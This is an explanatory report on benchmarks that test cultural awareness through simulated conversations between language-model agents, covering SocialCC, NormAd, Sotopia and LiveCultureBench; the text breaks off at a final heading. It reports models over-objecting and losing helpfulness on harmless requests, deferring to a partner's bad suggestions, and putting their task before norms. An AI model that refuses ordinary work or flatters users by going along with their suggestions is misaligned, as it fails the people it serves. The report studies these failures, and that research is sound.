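# Simulated cross-cultural conversations between language-model agents as a test of culturally aware behaviour

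## What a simulated cross-cultural conversation is and what it is used for

A simulated cross-cultural conversation is a written exchange between two or more language-model agents that play people from different cultures. Researchers assign each agent a nationality, a language or a set of customs, place the agents in a social situation such as a dinner or a work meeting, let them talk, and score the conversation. Most of these studies test whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, behaves acceptably toward someone whose customs it must consider. Others use simulated conversations to produce training material, or to estimate how human populations would respond to a question or an event. The method took its present form in 2023 and 2024, when researchers found that quizzes about customs left out much of what they wanted to know.

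### Agents, personas and judges

A language model by itself only produces text in reply to text. Programmers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary code that writes the prompts, collects the replies, keeps track of what has happened and calls the model again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. In the studies discussed here, an agent is a language model whose prompt gives it a role and a goal, and which speaks or acts in turns. A single model can play every character in a scene because the harness calls it separately for each one, with a different prompt.

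The persona, the part of the prompt that describes who the agent is, can be very short. In Wu, Lian and colleagues' *SocialCC* (2025), a test built from 3,060 intercultural scenarios, a typical persona gives only an age, a sex, a job and a country. The model has to fill in the rest, which carries a risk. *CultureConverse* (2026) cites evidence that synthetic personas can introduce demographic artefacts, patterns that come from the persona method and not from the population it is supposed to represent.

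A judge model is another language model that reads the finished transcript and assigns the scores. It usually has information that the agent under test lacked, most importantly the relevant cultural norm. A cultural norm is an expectation about behaviour that is widely shared in a group.

### One dinner, from prompt to score

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. It uses the norm that a dinner guest in Egypt should leave a small amount of food on the plate to signify abundance and show appreciation. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) took this norm from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference work on national customs.

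The researchers first write a scene and two personas. For example, Mona, a 52-year-old pharmacist in Cairo, has invited Peter, a 30-year-old engineer from Canada, to her home for the first time. Peter is the evaluated agent, also called the protagonist, target or learner. Mona is the partner agent, who creates the situation Peter responds to.

Both agents receive the scene and the personas. Mona's prompt also contains the norm, with instructions to serve generously and to treat an empty plate as a sign that the guest is still hungry. Peter's prompt omits the norm and adds only the goal of showing Mona that he enjoyed the meal. If his prompt included the norm, the test would measure whether the model can follow an instruction.

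The harness then calls the model with Mona's prompt. She welcomes Peter and sets a full plate in front of him. The harness adds her words to the transcript and calls the model again with the transcript and Peter's prompt. Peter praises the food and says he has finished every bite. Mona refills the plate. Peter protests that he is full, then politely finishes the second plate too. The exchange continues until one of them leaves or the harness reaches its turn limit.

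The judge model then receives the transcript, the norm and a set of criteria. It assesses whether Peter noticed a cultural difference without prompting, showed that he knew the rule, and acted in keeping with it while still coming across as a grateful guest. Peter was grateful, but he scores zero on every criterion that concerns the custom. The researchers repeat the procedure over hundreds or thousands of scenes and average the scores. Replies vary from run to run. Wu and colleagues set the agents' temperature, which controls randomness, to 1 for variety and the judge's to 0 for stability.

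Small details in Mona's prompt can change what the score measures. If she remarks that Egyptians always leave a little on the plate, Peter's next move shows only that the model can follow a hint. This is norm leakage, in which the partner agent reveals the norm that the evaluated agent was supposed to infer. If she gives no sign of the norm, Peter can succeed only by already knowing it.

### Why quizzes were not enough

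In earlier, static tests of culture, a model answered isolated questions. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) describes CulturalBench, for instance, as a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday activities, manners and local conventions in particular regions. Such questions are easy to mark and cover many countries. They show whether a model can produce a fact when asked.

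In *NormAd*, Rao and colleagues objected to direct questions, such as whether it is okay to eat with the left hand in India, and instead wrote 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, with every place name removed. In one about Egyptian etiquette, Michael empties his plate at Tom's house to show how much he liked the meal. The model must say whether this was acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "neutral". To help it, the model is given either the name of the country, the country plus an abstract value such as respect for the host's effort, or the rule itself.

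The models are long superseded, but the pattern in their scores helps explain what researchers did next. When given only the country, the best models were right 51 to 56 percent of the time. When given the rule, GPT-4 reached 87.6 percent and Mistral-7b-Instruct 81.8 percent, compared with 95.6 percent for two human annotators. GPT-4 had also written the stories, which may have raised its score. The models therefore sometimes failed to apply a rule they had just been given. They also approved too readily, and on stories where the right answer was "neutral", the best models averaged 42 percent even with the rule. This bias toward "yes" is a more serious flaw in conversation than in a quiz, because a conversation partner may suggest something offensive and expect the model to agree.

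In *NormAd*, a model still judges someone else's conduct, and the question identifies the act that matters, whereas nobody at Mona's table asks Peter whether an empty plate is acceptable. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, came closer to ordinary use by having models write stories and other texts for users and varying the nationality in the request. The texts changed with nationality and contained culturally relevant words. But the similarity between the texts for different countries correlated only weakly with those countries' cultural values, so the culturally relevant words were poor evidence of deeper cultural adaptation.

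A transcript from *SocialCC* shows why it is useful to test models in conversation. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o played Kim, a Japanese schoolboy choosing a present for a Japanese friend who had got into college. The partner agent proposed lilies, and Kim called this a great idea. When the partner then asked whether lilies suited someone from Japan, Kim replied that they can be associated with funerals there and suggested cherry blossoms or a bonsai tree. The model would have answered correctly in a quiz, but in conversation it used the fact only after a question had pointed to it. This difference between stating a norm when asked and acting on it unasked is the knowledge–behaviour gap, which most designs in this field aim to measure.

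### Generative agents and Sotopia

The technique for putting agents into a shared scene came from work that had little to do with culture. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled a small video-game town with 25 characters, all run by GPT-3.5. Each began as one paragraph about a job, a family and some neighbours. Because a model of that time could not take in days of experience at once, the program stored every observation as a sentence and selected the most useful ones before each action, by the sum

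score = recency + importance + relevance,

with each term scaled to run from 0 to 1. Recency fell by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. The model itself rated importance from 1 to 10, and relevance measured how close the memory's wording lay to the current situation. From one instruction, that a character wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, invitations spread through the town and five agents turned up at the right time.

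Park and colleagues wanted characters that an observer would find believable, in the tradition of animated film and computer games. The party is not evidence of whether real townspeople would have behaved the same way.

In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) turned the simulated encounter into a test. They combined 90 scenarios with 40 characters to make 450 tasks, such as selling a chair or sharing a blanket. Each agent had a goal that its partner could not see. On its turn, an agent could speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave, and each encounter lasted at most 20 turns. GPT-4 then scored both agents on seven dimensions: goal completion, believability, new knowledge, keeping secrets, the relationship, social rules and material gain.

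Two of the results are directly relevant to the cultural studies that followed. Llama-2-70b-chat matched or beat GPT-3.5 on several static language tests but mostly did worse in conversation, often losing its persona or failing to answer its partner. A weak partner also worsened the performance of a strong one, even GPT-4, so a conversational score, unlike a quiz score, partly depends on how the models are paired.

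Sotopia's characters had personalities, moral values and secrets, but Zhou and colleagues did not list nationality among their attributes, and only the "social rules" score covered manners. Later designs kept the same structure of scenario, persona, goal, turns and judge, but made culture the source of difficulty. *Don't Box Me In* (2026), a study of cultural adaptation, still reports results on Sotopia.

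### Awareness, knowledge and behaviour

To decide what a conversation should test, researchers drew on decades of research in intercultural communication on why people posted abroad succeed or fail. Following this research, Wu and colleagues divide cultural competence into three abilities. Cultural awareness is noticing that something in the interaction is inappropriate for someone involved. Cultural knowledge is knowing the relevant facts, both everyday customs and the values common in a country. Cultural behaviour is adapting one's conduct to avoid conflict while still achieving one's goal.

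Nejadgholi and colleagues review three broader theories of human cultural competence that lie behind this work. Milton Bennett's model (1986) describes six stages, from denying that cultures differ to making several cultural perspectives part of one's own identity. Christopher Earley and Soon Ang's "cultural intelligence" (2003) has four parts: motivation, knowledge, monitoring of one's own thinking, and behaviour. Darla Deardorff's model (2006) is a cycle that runs from attitudes such as curiosity, through knowledge and skills, to effective and appropriate communication. Nejadgholi and colleagues leave out motivation and attitudes when they apply these models to AI, because a transcript shows only what a system wrote, not whether anything like openness or respect lay behind it. That caution seems right, but it also means that a high score on a simulation does not amount to what Bennett or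 Deardorff meant by competence in a person.

Studies use the same terms differently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Nejadgholi and colleagues use "awareness" for the accurate recall of facts, which Wu and colleagues call knowledge. Nejadgholi and colleagues' other two levels are "sensitivity", the respectful framing of a first answer, and "competence", adjustment as new cues emerge. They argue that only multi-turn simulations or studies with real users can test competence. This report uses the terms as Wu and colleagues do. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) uses different categories again, but it also distinguishes between detecting that culture matters, knowing the facts, and applying them.

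The transcripts do not show the three abilities building on one another, with knowledge as the base. Kim had knowledge without awareness. Wu and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a Llama 3 model avoided giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch woman because of their association with death in China, without showing that it knew they stand for mourning in the Netherlands. At Mona's table, Peter could do something similar by noticing that his plate is refilled each time he empties it, and leaving a little food the third time.

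### Playing a culture and adjusting to one

Enactment means behaving as a member of an assigned culture would. Accommodation means adjusting one's behaviour to a partner from another culture. Mona's part calls mainly for enactment and Peter's for accommodation, and success in one is little evidence of success in the other. A model might play Mona very well, pressing food on her guest and worrying when he clears his plate, but then clear the plate twice when cast as Peter. Or it might accommodate Mona as Peter by leaving a tactful mouthful, but fail to enact a Canadian because it answers her question about dinners at home so blandly that Peter could come from anywhere. Kim's lilies were also a failure of enactment, since Kim was himself supposed to be Japanese.

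The demands for believability and accommodation can also conflict. A Canadian engineer on a first visit to Egypt may well not know the rule about the plate, so a model playing the engineer faithfully would empty it. A judge should approve of this as believable but not as accommodating. *SocialCC* has this problem in a sample scene that tells a model to act as a Moroccan programmer and scores it on whether it knows that 27 April is King's Day in the Netherlands, which a real Moroccan programmer might not know. A low score can therefore result from either the model's ignorance or its good acting, and one would have to question the model outside its role to tell which.

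Accommodation should also fit the individual, who may not share the customs of the country. Suppose Mona has said she hates waste. A guest who still leaves food because Egyptians expect it is applying a stereotype. *CCBENCH* (2026), which tests models on health queries, accounts for this by including some personas who want a cultural norm followed and others who want it avoided. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 2FA/(F + A), where F is the rate at which the model correctly follows the norm and A is the rate at which it correctly avoids it. A model that applies the norm to everyone has F = 1 and A = 0, so it scores zero. A model with F = 0.9 and A = 0.3 scores 0.45, whereas a simple average would give it 0.6.

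### Testing models, making data, predicting people

The same dinner can serve three purposes, and the evidence that would justify one of them may be irrelevant to another.

A conversation meant to test a model needs construct validity, which is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is named after. The norm has to be right and the judge has to apply it correctly, and neither is guaranteed. Mona need not resemble a real Egyptian pharmacist in every respect, as long as she creates the situation the norm covers and does not reveal the answer. Trying several different partners helps, given what Zhou and colleagues found about weak ones.

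Other researchers use the transcripts to train a model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science*, give CulturePark, an earlier cross-cultural role-play system, as an example of this use. Researchers then need to show that the trained model improves on tests from an independent source. Stilted dialogue might still teach the model something useful. Wrong or caricatured customs are a bigger worry because the trained model learns them, and the error may never show if the same kind of model that wrote the dialogue also writes the test.

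Predicting how people behave is the most demanding use of a simulation. Zhang and colleagues give 100 agents personas drawn from the World Values Survey, a large international poll, let them post messages and vote on a survey question, and measure how far the votes in each country differ from real respondents' answers. Claims about human beings need some comparison of this kind, even when the agents do well on a test of manners. An agent that never gave offence would get full marks as Mona's guest but would poorly predict how real Canadians behave at dinner in Cairo.

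## Conversations in which a scripted partner provokes a cultural mistake

The most tightly scripted of these designs gives the partner agent a cultural norm and has it suggest breaking that norm. Wu and colleagues used this design in *SocialCC*, the test with the Japanese schoolboy and the lilies. They presented it in July 2025 as the first benchmark of cultural competence through interaction, and concluded that models do not use all their knowledge of other cultures in conversation. They also published their prompts and five transcripts, so readers can check how far the scores support that conclusion.

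### The scenarios

The 3,060 scenarios, all written by people, cover 60 countries on six continents, with the most in Asia (1,324) and the fewest in Oceania (126). Each scenario has three characters, two of whom talk and make plans about the third, such as a friend in hospital or a colleague whose working hours they need to settle.

Every scenario contains a custom and a cultural value. The custom, which Wu and colleagues call cultural commonsense, comes from the Cultural Atlas and concerns either etiquette or an important date. One example is that one should not serve pork to a Saudi colleague. The value comes from the World Values Survey and is worded as a statement about a whole country, such as that people from Vietnam have a great deal of confidence in the press. The researchers used a statement only for countries where more than 80 percent of respondents agreed with it.

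Both agents receive the scene, the three profiles and their own goals. Only the partner agent (the "antagonist") receives the custom and the value, with instructions to bring up things that may cause a cultural conflict. The evaluated agent is told everyone's nationality but nothing about their customs. The two agents have 20 rounds to reach their goals.

The person whose customs matter is usually absent, so the evaluated agent gets no sign that anyone is uncomfortable. Peter at least had a refilled plate as a clue. Here the model has to connect a nationality in its prompt with a date or a kind of flower while the other speaker pushes ahead with a plan.

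### King's Day in three steps

Wu and colleagues explain the procedure with an example in which three programmers, on 24 April, have to finish a project by the end of the month. Jim is from Thailand, Sasha from Morocco and Mary from the Netherlands, where 27 April is King's Day, a national holiday. Jim, the partner agent, knows about the holiday and has been told that Dutch people highly value leisure time. Sasha is the evaluated agent, and her goal is to decide on a suitable schedule.

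Jim opens with the provocation by proposing overtime from 25 to 28 April. Of the three models that play Sasha, GPT-4o answers that Mary has a holiday on the 27th because of King's Day. Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B accept the plan.

Jim then remarks that Sasha has not mentioned that 27 April is a special day, and asks whether everyone will be comfortable working that day. Llama now names King's Day, while Mistral replies only that it is ready to discuss the schedule. This step is meant to distinguish a model that has information about the holiday but did not use it until prompted from one that lacks the information.

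Finally, Jim goes against the shared value by asking whether they could invite Mary to work overtime on the 27th even though it is a holiday. GPT-4o says that people in the Netherlands value leisure and suggests the 28th, Llama suggests working efficiently on the 26th, and Mistral agrees that everyone should be available at weekends.

The partner is instructed to ask whether the first suggestion might be unacceptable even if the evaluated agent has already rejected it without giving a cultural reason. If the agent still does not see the problem, the partner explains the custom and moves on.

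### The four scores

GPT-4o, the judge model, assigns four scores; it agreed with human annotators 84 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the score. Awareness is 1 if the agent identifies the cultural problem without a prompt and 0 if it does not. Commonsense knowledge is 1 if the agent states the specific custom, and value knowledge is 1 if it states the specific value. Behaviour has four levels:

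- 3: the agent achieves its goal and respects the other people's norms.
- 2: it respects their norms but sacrifices its goal.
- 1: it pursues its goal and disregards their norms.
- 0: it fails at the goal and causes a conflict.

GPT-4.1 received a 0 in 0.03 percent of conversations, a 1 in 41.95 percent, a 2 in 0.29 percent and a 3 in 57.73 percent. Its mean is therefore

(0 × 0.0003) + (1 × 0.4195) + (2 × 0.0029) + (3 × 0.5773) = 2.157,

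which matches the published figure. Almost every conversation scores either 1 or 3, so the mean is very nearly 1 + 2p, where p is the share of 3s. A mean of 2.157 out of 3 might suggest that the model behaved well 72 percent of the time, when it actually received full marks in 58 percent of conversations. An agent that always got its way and never respected anyone's values would still average 1.

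The judge prompt that Wu and colleagues print also reverses the two middle levels of the scale defined in the main text. In the prompt, 2 means achieving the goal without respecting the value, and 1 means respecting the value without achieving the goal. If the judge followed that prompt, GPT-4.1 almost never disregarded anyone's values but failed at its own goal in 42 percent of conversations, which is hard to believe when the goals are as easy as choosing a gift. The main text's definition is more plausible, but it is unclear from the paper which one the scores reflect. A score of 3 means the same under both, so the share of 3s is the safer figure for comparing models.

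### What the models scored

Wu and colleagues tested 14 models, the newest of them from spring 2025 and all now superseded. The table gives eight of them.

| Model | Awareness | Commonsense knowledge | Value knowledge | Behaviour, mean (0–3) | Behaviour, share scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0.692 | 0.581 | 0.447 | 2.157 | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.683 | 0.528 | 0.415 | 2.041 | 51.9% |
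| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.648 | 0.452 | 0.407 | 2.016 | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.448 | 0.607 | 0.313 | 1.985 | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.370 | 0.498 | 0.366 | 1.959 | 49.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.323 | 0.446 | 0.293 | 1.978 | 48.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.304 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 1.868 | 42.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.224 | 0.220 | 0.214 | 1.689 | 34.4% |

GPT-4o stated the custom more often than any other model, in 61 percent of scenarios, but noticed the problem unprompted in only 45 percent. GPT-4.1 stated the custom slightly less often and noticed the problem in 69 percent. Even the small Llama 3.1 8B was 20 points ahead of GPT-4o on awareness. (The King's Day example is unrepresentative in this respect, since GPT-4o notices the holiday there and Llama misses it.)

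The behaviour scores are much closer together than the awareness scores. Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-3.5 by 33 points on awareness but by less than two points in its share of full marks for behaviour. The small gap is understandable because someone has usually mentioned the custom by the final step of the conversation, and the judge's prompt ties the behaviour score to the value, not the custom.

### Values by topic and region

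The models did better on values related to economics, corruption and political culture than on those related to migration and happiness. Wu and colleagues conclude that models interpret values from a secular-rational perspective, which makes them less effective with more traditional societies. The World Values Survey uses "secular-rational" to describe outlooks that put less weight on religion, family ties and authority.

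The wording of the statements suggests another explanation. Whatever country it has in mind, a chatbot will tend to speak in line with the corruption statement, which is about never having to pay bribes, and the political culture statement, which is that army rule is bad. The three migration statements are that immigration increases crime, that it increases unemployment, and that the government should strictly limit the number of foreigners. One social values statement is that people would not like to have homosexuals as neighbours. A model may know that most people in a country hold one of these views and still decline to voice it or go along with it, and the judge would mark the model down. The label "happiness" is misleading, because the only statement under it is that most people can be trusted.

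Comparisons between regions have a similar problem, because the researchers selected statements country by country. Each region has its own mix, so a high score may mean only that a region's statements were easier. The models as a group did best on the values of Confucian societies, with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B especially strong. GPT-4.1 was fairly consistent on English-speaking countries, and Mistral 7B did comparatively well on Latin American concerns such as inequality and distrust of institutions.

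Wu and colleagues found that the models had wider knowledge of customs in countries that feature heavily in training data, such as Germany and China. For the United States and Croatia, however, the models showed considerable knowledge but little awareness. It is unclear how many conversations the Croatia result is based on, as Croatia is missing from the paper's list of scenarios by country.

### Whether the scores show a knowledge–behaviour gap

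*SocialCC* was the first attempt to measure the knowledge–behaviour gap in simulated dialogue. Comparing its knowledge and behaviour scores does not measure this gap, because the two scores can concern unrelated matters. In one published scenario, the custom is that Saudis avoid pork and the value is Vietnamese confidence in the press. An agent that mishandles the value has not failed to apply what it knows about the custom.

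When only values are considered, all 14 models received full marks for behaviour more often than they stated the value. GPT-4o stated it in 31 percent of conversations and received full marks in 49 percent. A person can likewise refuse to bribe a Dutch doctor without knowing what the Dutch think about bribery.

The remaining two measures, commonsense knowledge and awareness, do concern the same custom. GPT-4o stated the custom in 60.7 percent of scenarios and noticed the problem in 44.8 percent, so in at least 15.9 percent it knew the custom but did not use that knowledge unprompted. The true figure could be higher, since the model may sometimes have noticed a problem without knowing the custom. Nine of the 14 models scored higher on knowledge than on awareness. The other five, including GPT-4.1, scored higher on awareness, and their averages are compatible with never having missed a problem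 when they knew the custom. The transcripts clearly show that models sometimes know the custom and miss the problem, but Wu and colleagues do not report how many scenarios this happened in for each model. Its frequency is therefore uncertain, and it probably varies a great deal between models.

The most puzzling results came from Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged the problem in 64.8 percent of scenarios but stated the custom in only 45.2 percent. In at least 19.6 percent, therefore, it objected without giving the right reason. Wu and colleagues attribute this pattern in the Llama 3 models to inference from related norms, as in the case of the Dutch woman and the chrysanthemums. They support this by reporting that flagging a problem without stating the custom was more common in etiquette scenarios than in those about dates. One can guess that a flower might suggest mourning, but one can't infer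 from related customs that the Dutch have a holiday on 27 April.

General caution would produce the same pattern, since flowers, alcohol and pork are well-known sources of trouble and dates are not. Llama 3.1 8B does tend to be cautious. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark of 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, classifies free answers by whether they satisfy a norm, violate it or do neither. On strict norms, 49 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers satisfied the norm, about half a percent violated it and the rest did neither. In *SocialCC*, the agent has to identify and explain a difference to earn the point for awareness, so a vague answer would not earn it, but a stock warning that flowers can mean death in some cultures might.

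The procedure itself may also be responsible. In the chrysanthemum transcript, the partner accepts the objection, agrees to sunflowers and changes the subject. It never asks what chrysanthemums mean in the Netherlands, so the model has no chance to explain. An early objection, which scores well on awareness, can therefore lower a model's knowledge score.

Wu and colleagues contrast GPT-4o, which agrees to a pork buffet without taking a Saudi friend into account, with Llama 3 70B, which steers the group elsewhere. They describe the scenario as the same, but GPT-4o was playing a Vietnamese student and Llama an Egyptian, who opens with an Arabic greeting and mentions "our Muslim friends". The contrast is weaker than it seems because the Egyptian persona may have led Llama to avoid pork regardless of the Saudi guest.

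### Separating ignorance from deference

A cleaner test would establish what the model knows outside the conversation. *CultureForest* does this for single questions, though not for dialogue. It counts a model as knowing a norm only if the model judges the norm true and its negation false. Models answered more accurately when they knew most of the relevant norms. But GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the leading models despite knowing the fewest norms, so models differ in how well they use their knowledge as well as in how much they have. For the smallest Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, knowing the norms made almost no difference to accuracy. Some of their apparent knowledge may have been luck, because a model guessing at random would pass the check a quarter of the time.

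*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to two-option questions with their free answers on 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. Given the country, Llama 3.1 8B picked the documented behaviour from two options 75.6 percent of the time but recommended it in only 58.2 percent of free answers. For Qwen-3.5-27B the figures were 87.3 and 74.5 percent. Guessing accounts for much of this apparent gap between knowledge and behaviour. A model that knew 74.6 percent of the answers and guessed the rest at random would also score 87.3 percent on the two-option questions, and 74.6 percent is almost equal to Qwen's free-answer score. The same correction gives 51 percent for Llama, which is below its free-answer score. The correction is rough because models do not guess purely at random, but it shows that a drop from multiple choice to free answers is poor evidence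 of unused knowledge.

Their other experiment is more directly relevant to *SocialCC*. When the prompt stated a false norm, such as that Indonesians open presents as soon as they receive them, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's free answers that fitted the real norm fell from 58.2 to 17.6 percent. Models followed the false norm even in scenarios they had answered correctly when given only the country, so they already had the relevant knowledge. Training on examples with false norms raised the share of correct free answers under a false norm to between 85 and 93 percent, including for countries absent from the training examples.

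Jim does not state a false norm when he proposes overtime on King's Day, but he implies that the date is fine. Sasha's agreement could come from the general readiness to say yes that Rao and colleagues saw in their stories about etiquette. A model with that weakness would also accept many bad suggestions that have nothing to do with culture. Having the partner ask an open question should help distinguish this deference from a failure to think of the custom. If Kim's friend had asked what flowers to bring and Kim had suggested lilies, the model would have failed to think of the custom. If Kim had suggested cherry blossom, his enthusiasm for lilies in the original conversation would look like deference.

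### What the partner's questions give away

The awareness score is fairly safe from norm leakage because it depends on what the agent does before any hint. The knowledge scores come later and are more exposed. The partner's instructions forbid it from stating the custom in its first question, but the question still shows that there is a problem and which suggestion caused it. How much more it reveals depends on how the partner improvises. When Jim asks about a special day, Sasha still has to work out which holiday he means. In the pork scenario, the partner asks whether the buffet might be culturally inappropriate "especially considering we have Emily with us", which identifies the food, the person and the kind of problem, so the agent only has to remember that Emily is Saudi.

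If the agent misses the hint in the partner's question, the partner gives the answer. In a scenario about a patient from Brazil, GPT-4o agrees to bring purple orchids and responds to the hint by saying that cultural interpretations vary. The partner then explains that the orchids are associated with mourning in Brazil and suggests sunflowers, and GPT-4o replies that sunflowers sound perfect. Wu and colleagues rightly present this as a failure of both awareness and knowledge. But the judge's instructions for the knowledge score require only that the agent mention the correct custom. They do not exclude a custom that the partner mentioned first, so an agent could get the point by repeating the partner's explanation.

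Leakage is worse for values. In the third step the partner is supposed to contradict the value, but in several transcripts the partner states it instead. One partner remarks that people in Vietnam tend to trust the media, and GPT-4o agrees that they do. Another asks the Japanese schoolboy whether making his parents proud is one of his main goals in life, which is nearly word for word the value he is supposed to express, and he says "Absolutely". A model can therefore earn a point here by agreeing with its partner, the same habit that loses it the point in the first step.

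These exchanges also test how well a model portrays a character from a given culture. In four of the five published transcripts, the value belongs to the evaluated agent's own country, so the model is playing a Japanese, Vietnamese, Egyptian or Czech character rather than accommodating someone else. The behaviour score combines portrayal and accommodation, and nobody has reported how much each contributes.

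One remedy is to remove the questions. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) does this with a partner that never states the norm, so the agent has to infer it. Researchers using a scripted design could fix the wording of the hints and score knowledge only on what the agent adds to them.

### The need for scenarios without a conflict

When Wu and colleagues validated their scenarios, they checked that each goal could cause a cultural conflict. Neither the paper nor its appendix describes any scenarios without that potential. The awareness score therefore counts correct detections but not false alarms, so an agent that objected to every suggestion on cultural grounds could score close to 1.

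Control conversations without a cultural conflict would show whether an agent recognises real problems or just objects readily. Discernment could be measured as H − F, where H is the share of real problems an agent notices and F is the share of harmless suggestions it objects to. Llama 3.1 8B has an H of 0.648, so its discernment would be 0.548 if its F were 0.10, but only 0.148 if its F were 0.50. GPT-4o has an H of 0.448 and would score 0.398 with an F of 0.05, which is below Llama's first score but well above its second. No one has measured F in *SocialCC*, so its awareness ranking may partly reflect how readily models object.

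Other researchers have built controls of this kind outside role-play. Rao and colleagues included neutral stories in which the supposed norm did not apply, and human annotators who saw the rule labelled 98 percent of these stories correctly. The personas in *CCBENCH* who want a norm avoided serve a similar purpose. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 prompts for each norm, including some irrelevant to it, but did not report results for the irrelevant prompts separately.

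The closest model for *SocialCC* is *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents that shop and search discussion forums for a user. It matches 618 requests that break a norm with 607 that respect one. For example, a user buying a present for a new mother in China asks for either a loudly ticking clock, which is an unlucky gift there, or a baby blanket. With its original prompt, GPT-4 recognised 5 percent of the norm-breaking shopping requests. When the researchers added two culturally sensitive examples and told it to explain any refusal, it recognised 32 percent, but its helpfulness on harmless shopping requests fell from 91 to 72 percent. On the forum tasks, the same change raised recognition from 6 to 53 percent and helpfulness from 73 to 78 percent. Greater awareness can therefore make an agent less useful, though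 it does not always do so, and a test without harmless requests would have missed the drop in helpfulness on the shopping tasks.

Adapting this to King's Day would take little work. In half the conversations, Jim would propose overtime on 28 April, an ordinary day, and Sasha would be right to agree. Jim would then ask, exactly as before, whether she is sure everyone will be comfortable with the date. If the model then claims that the 28th is a Dutch holiday, it is reacting to the question.

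## A day in a simulated multicultural town

In *SocialCC*, two agents discuss a single plan, so the evaluated agent has little to attend to besides the other agent's suggestion. An agent at work is usually busy with something else when a question of manners comes up. *LiveCultureBench*, presented by Pham, Qu and colleagues in March 2026, includes that distraction. The evaluated agent lives in a small town, has a goal to reach in a day, and keeps meeting people who try to talk it into breaking the customs of its own culture. The researchers reported that agents broke more norms in culturally mixed company while completing nearly as much of their goals. They concluded that models often put the task before appropriate behaviour.

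### The town and its residents

The town has 110 locations connected by paths, including 22 apartments, 20 offices and 20 restaurants. An agent can walk only to a neighbouring location and talk face to face only with others in the same location, though it also has a phone. Each of the 1,000 residents has an age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationships with others, such as a spouse, flatmate or manager.

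Pham and colleagues based the population on census figures for Melbourne, but their nationality figures seem to be for ancestry. The shares of the five largest groups, from English at 24.8 percent to Scottish at 6.9 percent, are identical to the ancestry figures for the city in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2021 Census All persons QuickStats*. Ancestry is a poor guide to customs. According to the bureau's *People in Greater Melbourne who were born in Scotland*, 349,731 people in the area reported Scottish ancestry, of whom 84 percent were born in Australia and 5 percent in Scotland. The simulation would treat them all as Scots with Scottish norms. The town has no Indian residents, although India is the most common overseas birthplace in the census.

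The choice of population figures affects the results, even though a test of a model does not need to represent Melbourne accurately. About seven in ten residents are English, Australian, Irish or Scottish, so a group that counts as multicultural may consist of people whose manners differ very little.

### One time step

Suppose Eleni, a Greek accountant, has to arrange a farewell lunch for a colleague. Eleni is invented, but the prompts described here are the ones Pham and colleagues published. A plan divides her goal into subtasks, such as inviting the guests and booking a table.

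At each time step, the harness sends the model that plays Eleni her profile, goal, plan and current subtask, along with the time and a list of the people around her and their roles. The model must choose one action. It can move, talk, wait, use the phone, or do something specific to the place, such as ordering food in a restaurant. If Eleni orders, a conversation with the waiter begins.

Gemini 3 Pro normally plays the waiter and all the other residents. The waiter's prompt contains Eleni's profile, her goal, and the norms that apply to her in a restaurant, which Pham and colleagues took from a collection called CultureBank. It also contains instructions to be challenging, sometimes blunt or rude, and to steer her toward violating those norms. For example, one norm might be that whoever invites the guests pays for them. The waiter remarks that the kitchen is about to close and that paying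 separately would be quicker, and Eleni agrees.

The judge model (also Gemini 3 Pro by default), which Pham and colleagues call the verifier, then checks whether Eleni has completed the current subtask and marks each listed norm as violated or not. It also judges, yes or no, whether her behaviour was plausible for her profile, coherent with the conversation and possible in the setting. The day ends when she reaches her goal or after 30 steps. Each resident is the evaluated agent once, so every model is tested on 1,000 simulated days.

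### How the scores work

Goal completion is the share of subtasks that the agent finishes:

G = c / m,

where c is the number of completed subtasks and m is the number in the plan. The norm violation score for one time step t is the share of listed norms that the agent breaks:

V(t) = b(t) / K(t),

where b(t) is the number of broken norms and K(t) is the number listed. Averaging V(t) over the steps gives the violation score V for the day. The results tables report norm adherence, where higher is better, which corresponds to 1 − V.

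If the verifier's list for the restaurant has five norms, Eleni's mistake with the bill gives a violation score of 1/5 = 0.2 for that step. If the list for a gym has two norms and she violates one, the score is 1/2 = 0.5. The gym violation scores two and a half times as high, even if nobody would consider it worse.

The verifier cannot mark a norm as irrelevant, so it counts a norm about tipping as respected while Eleni is still reading the menu. Adding such norms to the list would raise her adherence. The number of available norms ranges from 346 for Scottish residents to 4,781 for English ones. This makes comparisons between cultures risky unless the lists at each step are of similar length.

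The average violation also depends on how quickly an agent finishes. If Eleni's only violation is 0.2, her average is 0.04 over a day of five steps but 0.01 over a day of 20. Since the day ends when she reaches her goal, an efficient agent is penalised more for the same mistake than a slower one.

All the norms on the list belong to Eleni's own nationality, so a high score mainly shows that a model can play a Greek accountant under pressure. It is weak evidence that the model can adapt to other people's norms, and the scoring can even penalize adapting. If a guest from another country insists on paying his own share because that is normal for him, and Eleni lets him, the verifier would have grounds to mark a violation.

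### What the models did

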